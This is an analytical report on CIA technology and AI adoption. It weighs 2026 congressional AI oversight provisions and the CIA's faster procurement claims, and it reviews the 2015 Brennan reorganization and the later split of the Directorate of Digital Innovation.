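- a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified
- guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and a review of the controls on what information they can reach
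- a security assessment before agencies buy certain technology made in China or linked to its government
- a ban on models that have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent, unless the agency or the vendor fixes the problem

Labeling would have helped show how much of the CIA's first AI-generated report a person wrote. The advance reports could cause delay, depending on what counts as "novel". If every new version of a model qualified, the paperwork might be constant. If only new kinds of tasks did, such as letting AI agents choose which intelligence to collect, the burden would be small and Congress would still learn about the decisions that matter most.

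The Senate committee also wants speed. It encouraged the CIA to use AI to declassify the records of the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses. It also supported faster clearances for leading AI vendors and researchers so that they could share information about foreign threats. It endorsed the Government Accountability Office's finding that the DNI's data on the overall clearance process had serious reliability problems, which means Congress can't say with much confidence where contractors' clearances get stuck.

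*Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), an announcement from Senator Warner's office, says the bill "enhances support to and oversight of" the agencies' use of AI. An agency could meet both aims by buying a model in six months and then monitoring it closely for years. The aims conflict when the checks have to come before the first use, or when the same few specialists must test the software and write the reports.

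No final intelligence act had appeared by early December 2026. In mid-October, the defense bill, which could again carry the intelligence act, had passed the full House but had cleared only a committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed material from the House debate and no final text. The two committees could combine their AI provisions or drop the ones they disagree on, as they did with the House's open-source reforms a year earlier.

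### The CIA's new buying rules

On February 9, 2026, the CIA announced its own plan to speed up procurement through central vetting of vendors and a simpler process for authorizing IT. The CIA (2026) promised that these changes would "significantly reduce" the time from defining a requirement to receiving operating authority, but it gave neither the current time nor a target. In Bloomberg Law's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026), Ellis described partnerships with startups and established companies in AI, biotechnology, financial technology and microchips.

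The agency also set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of access for companies. Ratcliffe admitted that different parts of the CIA had not coordinated well when they approached the same firm. Startups no longer have to guess which office might want their product. But the new office can't by itself shorten security tests, and it could add delays if it has too few staff.

In a June speech, Ratcliffe reported "nearly 400 acquisitions in just 6 months" and said the CIA was moving toward completing most acquisitions within six months. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the agency had completed the purchases under the new framework. The dates only partly support MeriTalk's account. Six months before the speech was about the start of January, nearly six weeks before the CIA announced the framework on February 9. If the CIA bought at a steady rate, it made roughly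 85 of the 400 purchases before the announcement. Others must have started before it, because a purchase that began on February 9 had less than five months to finish before Ratcliffe spoke. The CIA may have used parts of the framework before announcing it, but Ratcliffe did not say so.

Ratcliffe also did not say what the agency had bought. Buying 400 new systems for the whole agency would be extraordinary, but the purchases could also have been routine renewals of software licenses. His old figure of up to 24 months covered technology "at the enterprise level", and the speech does not show that the 400 purchases were of that kind. If most were small, the CIA might have bought many of them quickly under the old rules too.

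A count of purchases doesn't measure how long each one took. An agency that always has 1,600 purchases under way would complete about 400 every six months even if each took two years. To show that buying has become faster, the CIA would need to compare how long similar purchases typically took before and after February 2026. It could give Congress that comparison in classified form if the details are sensitive.

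It is also unclear whether the six-month goal includes security approval. Ratcliffe described acquisition and security assessment as separate stages of the old process. If the goal covers only acquisition, and an assessment still takes at least nine months, the analysts would wait 15 months or more for their Persian program, compared with 33 months under the old process. The timeline in the February announcement ran through operating authority, which suggests the goal may include security approval, but the announcement contained no six-month target.

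*The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*, an unsigned opinion piece by a former federal official in The Cipher Brief, welcomed the framework and the choice of Efstathia Fragogiannis, who came from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to lead procurement. But the author had seen "bold announcements" before and expected the hard part to be getting them past "entrenched processes". The piece called for agencies to "buy smarter" and reward results. It offered no data on the CIA's purchases, so it is better evidence of how such reforms usually go than of this one's progress.

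### The case for slower checks

*CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) centers on Ratcliffe's remark to technology companies and officials that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists. Ratcliffe is right that no software is free of risk, but the congressional rules require agencies to identify and keep monitoring risks, not to eliminate them.

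How long the CIA should spend on this depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a program that summarizes foreign newspapers makes a mistake, an analyst can check the original article and the vendor can correct the program the next week. The agency can experiment there and "course correct", as Ratcliffe proposed. If a program with access to reports from human sources leaks a name, the source may be arrested or killed, and correcting the program afterward won't undo that. The November 2026 breach shows that attackers do get in, though the system they breached was unclassified.

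Ratcliffe said the CIA was delegating authority "to the lowest possible level" so that the people closest to a problem could make the decisions. Those people are well placed to judge whether a translation program is useful, but they are less likely to know that another office has found a flaw in the same vendor's software or that the agency already relies too heavily on that vendor. Central vetting could catch some of these problems, provided the central staff can stop a purchase that a local team wants.

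Slow checks also create security risks. The House subcommittee warned in 2020 that late software may be outdated when it arrives and may contain unpatched flaws. It also wrote that the layers of review in national security "usually developed for sound reasons", even though their combined effect on software could be "deadly". Removing a layer safely therefore requires knowing which danger it was meant to prevent.

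The subcommittee's preferred example was Kessel Run, an Air Force software team that automated its tests for bugs and security problems and could then update its programs several times a day instead of waiting months. Automated tests probably suit ordinary software better than AI, because an AI model can pass a thousand test questions and still mishandle an unusual document. But they could give specialists more time for the systems that hold the most sensitive information. The CIA has not said whether its "streamlined" authorization process automates tests, adds staff to run them or skips some.

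## Did the 2015 reorganization help?

In 2015, long before the CIA changed its buying rules, Director John Brennan reorganized the whole agency, partly to get digital tools to officers sooner. The CIA does not appear to have published a study of whether this worked, and by 2026 it had dismantled part of Brennan's structure.

### What Brennan changed

In September 2014 Brennan asked a group of officers to examine how the agency was organized. In *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, Brennan (2015) attributed the changes that followed to the wider and more urgent range of problems facing policymakers and to technology advancing faster than ever before.

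Before the reorganization, case officers and analysts mostly worked in different offices for different bosses. Brennan complained that he often had no single person to hold accountable for spying in a given part of the world (Dilanian, *CIA chief announces sweeping agency overhaul*, 2015). On October 1, 2015, the agency opened ten mission centers. Six covered regions, such as Africa and the Near East, and four covered counterterrorism, counterintelligence, weapons and global issues (CIA, 2015). An assistant director ran each center and answered for all its work, from spying to analysis.

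The old directorates survived, but their role became training officers, setting standards and managing careers, while the centers directed the daily work. An analyst covering Nigeria would take assignments from the Africa center but depend on the Directorate of Analysis for promotion.

The DDI was a new directorate for digital specialists. It absorbed the DNI's Open Source Center, which became the Open Source Enterprise, according to FAS's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015). Sean Roche, the directorate's deputy head, told Federal News Network that the CIA had treated its ordinary office systems and its systems for clandestine work separately. If one organization owned both, he said, a tool built for one could reach the other sooner, and officers who ran cyber operations could help defend the agency's networks. The DDI would also retire old systems, spend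 the savings on data analysis and give digital specialists their own career path.

It would then place some of those specialists in the mission centers. CIO Dive quoted Brennan as saying he was trying to deploy "more and more of these open source specialists" there. If the Africa center wanted software to sort social media posts in Hausa, for example, a DDI officer working there might know that another center already had a suitable program, and could ask colleagues in the DDI to install it. Under the old structure, the analysts might not have known whom to ask.

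Brennan's best argument was that almost every CIA mission now had a digital side. Even checking the background of a possible source could involve searching databases, so it made little sense to leave digital work scattered among offices. The agency also had a lot of catching up to do in information technology. Stephen Slick, a former CIA official, said in FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015) that it had never been near the cutting edge, for reasons of security, culture and sometimes money.

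### Pillar's doubts and the fear of cozy analysts

In Brookings' *The CIA and the cult of reorganization*, former CIA analyst Paul Pillar argued that a reorganization is certain to disrupt work, while its benefits are uncertain. Officers get less intelligence work done while they get used to new bosses and work out who is responsible for what. Pillar thought Washington tends to reorganize when it has no better ideas, because a new organization chart is easy to show off and spares leaders a fight over budgets and priorities.

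Brennan wanted to remove the "seams" between units, where a problem can go unnoticed. Pillar answered that the centers would have seams too. An arms shipment from East Asia to a militia in the Near East, for example, could concern three of the ten new centers. Pillar preferred the existing compromise, in which the CIA had centers for a few subjects such as terrorism and had moved many other analysts and operators into neighboring offices.

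Pillar also expected specialists to lose some of their skill once the agency scattered them among the mission centers. He did not discuss the DDI, and his objection is weaker there because the DDI brought digital specialists together before lending some of them out.

Pillar rejected two common objections to Brennan's plan. He saw no reason mission centers couldn't do good long-range analysis, and he didn't think analysts would generally lose their objectivity by working with operators. The exception was covert action, which had corrupted some analysis of Central America in the 1980s but makes up only a small part of the agency's work.

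Other critics worried more about objectivity. Dilanian wrote that they feared an analyst would find it harder to question a source if he knew the case officer who had recruited that source. The head of the CIA's operations arm retired in January 2015 after voicing concerns about the plan, according to two unnamed former officials, though Brennan said the plan was not the reason. John McLaughlin, a former acting director who had advised Brennan on the plan, replied that putting analysts and operators together had always led to "a more powerful product". Neither side offered much evidence beyond experience.

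The same thing could happen with software. An analyst may be reluctant to tell the data scientist at the next desk that a year's work has produced a useless tool. But distance is also a problem, and the CSIS task force later found that data scientists often worked apart from the people they were supposed to help.

### The DDI's record

In an October 2024 account of the DDI's achievements, the CIA credited the directorate with better coordination between cyber offense and defense, and with giving the agency's chief information, data and security officers more direct influence over IT. It also described a 2019 overhaul of intelligence data, which aimed to let any officer with a valid need find what the agency had collected. The CIA gave no figures to support these claims. One success it listed, President Obama's switch to a daily briefing on a tablet, dates from 2013, two years before the DDI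 existed.

Director Ratcliffe's June 2026 speech casts some doubt on how well the data overhaul worked. In the CIA text, he announced an "aggressive data sprint" to standardize data across the agency and make it easier to find. The earlier overhaul evidently left a lot undone, although the agency may have acquired new kinds of data since 2019, and AI may need tidier data than people do. Ratcliffe's complaints about slow buying also apply to the DDI, because the 2024 account listed the acquisition office among the directorate's responsibilities.

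Inside the agency, the DDI was more popular than the rest of the reorganization. The columnist David Ignatius interviewed several dozen officers and veterans for The Day's *Keep the CIA on path to ‘modernization’*, published in January 2017, and reported "almost universal praise" for the new directorate. The mission centers were less popular at first. Two former senior operations officers called Brennan's effort "the revenge of the nerds", meaning the analysts. The head of the CIA's modernization task force said at first there seemed to be more bureaucracy and it was harder to get things done. In March 2016 the agency made 14 "course corrections". The praise for the DDI counts in its favor, but the directorate was only 15 months old then, so people may have been praising the idea more than the results.

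Roche had proposed a better test when he told FCW he would look at whether the agency took less time to deploy new applications. He told Federal News Network that other signs of success would include more DDI officers overseas and fewer contractors maintaining old systems. Deployment time is the most useful of these measures, since the CIA could send 200 more specialists abroad and still take a year to install a program. The agency does not appear to have published results for any of the measures.

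### Slick's four questions

Slick, who ran the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas, wanted evidence before anyone undid Brennan's work. The Strauss Center's *Slick on the Ongoing Restructuring at the CIA* (2016) quotes his view that it would be a mistake to reverse the reforms without "a rigorous and objective assessment" of their effect on the agency's core missions. The Intelligence Studies Project lists the four questions he proposed:

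- Had full integration of analysts and operators improved reporting from human sources and made the CIA's assessments more useful?
- Would the restructured agency be more effective at covert action?
- Was the DDI speeding up the adoption of digital technology, including the tools needed for new open sources?
- Would the changes help the whole intelligence community work together more closely?

Slick and Pillar disagreed less than they might seem to. When Pillar wrote in March 2015, making no change meant keeping the old structure. By May 2016, when Slick's argument appeared, officers had already changed bosses and learned new procedures, and going back would have disrupted their work again. Pillar's point that reorganizing is certain to cause disruption had become a reason to keep Brennan's structure, at least until someone had evidence against it.

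Nobody appears to have published the assessment Slick asked for. Mike Pompeo, who became director in 2017, spent about 60 days reviewing the changes internally. He told Gertz in *Director Pompeo Details How the CIA Is Changing Under President Trump* that parts of the reorganization made sense but that it had added an "enormous set of layers". He kept the mission centers and created a new one for Korea.

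The CIA's *Agency Reform Plan Proposals* (2020), a secret document from Pompeo's time as director that the agency later declassified, is the closest thing to a written verdict on the reorganization. In it, the CIA claimed that the new structure was increasing "agility". Asked on the form for at least one indicator of progress, with a target and a date, the agency answered that its structure changes when its leaders "deem necessary". The agency could meet that goal without giving any officer a better tool. The congressional intelligence committees may have seen a more rigorous assessment in secret.

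### Splitting the digital directorate

In October 2025 Ratcliffe took the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the CIA's hacking operations, out of the DDI and made it a mission center. The agency did not immediately announce the change. The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division* reported that the center's leaders now answer directly to Ratcliffe and that its work gets priority for money and staff. Around the same time, the CIA folded a Biden-era mission center for technology into other offices.

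Ratcliffe announced in June 2026 that what remained of the DDI had become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The cyber center took over the DDI's offensive duties, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*.

Open-source work also left the directorate, but Ratcliffe did not say where it went. FedScoop did not name a new owner, and neither did Starks, who covered the November 2026 breach of an open-source system. The CIA's web page *Directorate of Digital Innovation* still describes the old arrangement. The Open Source Enterprise might now report to the director, sit in another directorate or belong to the DNI's office. CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* noted in 2024 that the unit had already moved repeatedly within the CIA and the DNI's office. Its head at the time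 also guided open-source work across the intelligence community, so other agencies have reason to care where it went.

Ratcliffe may have split the DDI because combining its duties had failed. Its head was responsible for running office networks, hacking foreign governments and following foreign media, which are very different jobs. Ratcliffe said the narrower focus would "dramatically strengthen the foundation" of the agency's IT, so he presumably thought it needed strengthening after a decade of the DDI. Roche and the CIA's 2024 account both described keeping cyber offense and defense in one organization as a benefit, which the split gave up.

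But a unit can also leave because it has grown strong enough to operate on its own. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, explained the DDI's creation in similar terms. The DDI was built from an older cyber unit, and Hayden told FCW that once such a capability matures, "you can more productively disperse it". A former CIA official described the cyber center to The Record as a "huge outfit with a huge budget".

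In September 2026, Deputy Director Ellis defended the center's promotion by saying that its cyber operations made possible the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). But American forces captured Maduro at the start of January 2026, only about three months after the promotion. The center had spent the ten years before the promotion inside the DDI, so if its cyber work mattered as much as Ellis said, much of the skill behind it probably developed there. Ellis gave no details that would let outsiders check his claim.

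Success is the more likely reason the cyber center was promoted, since agencies rarely give a failing unit more money and a direct line to the director. Politics also played a part. Ratcliffe had promised at his confirmation hearing to make the CIA less cautious in cyberspace, so he might have promoted the center however well the DDI had run it. The evidence on IT and data is less favorable, though it comes mostly from a director explaining why he changed things. There is too little evidence to judge open source. A direct line to the director and a separate budget would be a promotion, but becoming a small part of a larger office might leave it the "second-class citizen" that Zegart described.

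The mission centers have lasted under presidents of both parties. Pillar feared they would make the agency less flexible, but the CIA has since opened several and closed at least one. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency was planning five of its own in September 2026. That suggests intelligence leaders like the model, though Pillar would point out that a liking for reorganization could also explain the plan.

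### Other reasons adoption sped up or stalled

A complete list of the technology the CIA adopted after 2015 would not show what the new structure contributed, because other factors also affected adoption. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officers would have wanted something like it however the agency was organized. Roche himself called the wider move to cloud computing "inevitable". Other factors slowed adoption. Slick told FCW that Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance had damaged trust between the agencies and technology companies. CSIS noted that Congress had alternately funded and underfunded open-source work, and that the agencies were wary of large datasets that might include information about Americans.

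Some of the CIA's digital work was outside the DDI. Dawn Meyerriecks, who counted the 137 AI pilots in 2017, led the separate Directorate of Science and Technology.

A researcher with access to classified records could get closer to an answer by comparing parts of the agency. Analysts and operators working on terrorism had sat side by side for a decade before 2015, so the reorganization changed less for them than for officers covering Africa. If sitting together speeds adoption, the wait between requesting a tool and using it should have fallen more in the Africa center than in the counterterrorism center. The DDI's effect is harder to test because it began serving the whole agency at once. But its specialists presumably reached some mission centers before others, and the researcher could check whether new tools soon followed. That comparison could mislead if the centers that got specialists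 first were already the most eager to use new technology.
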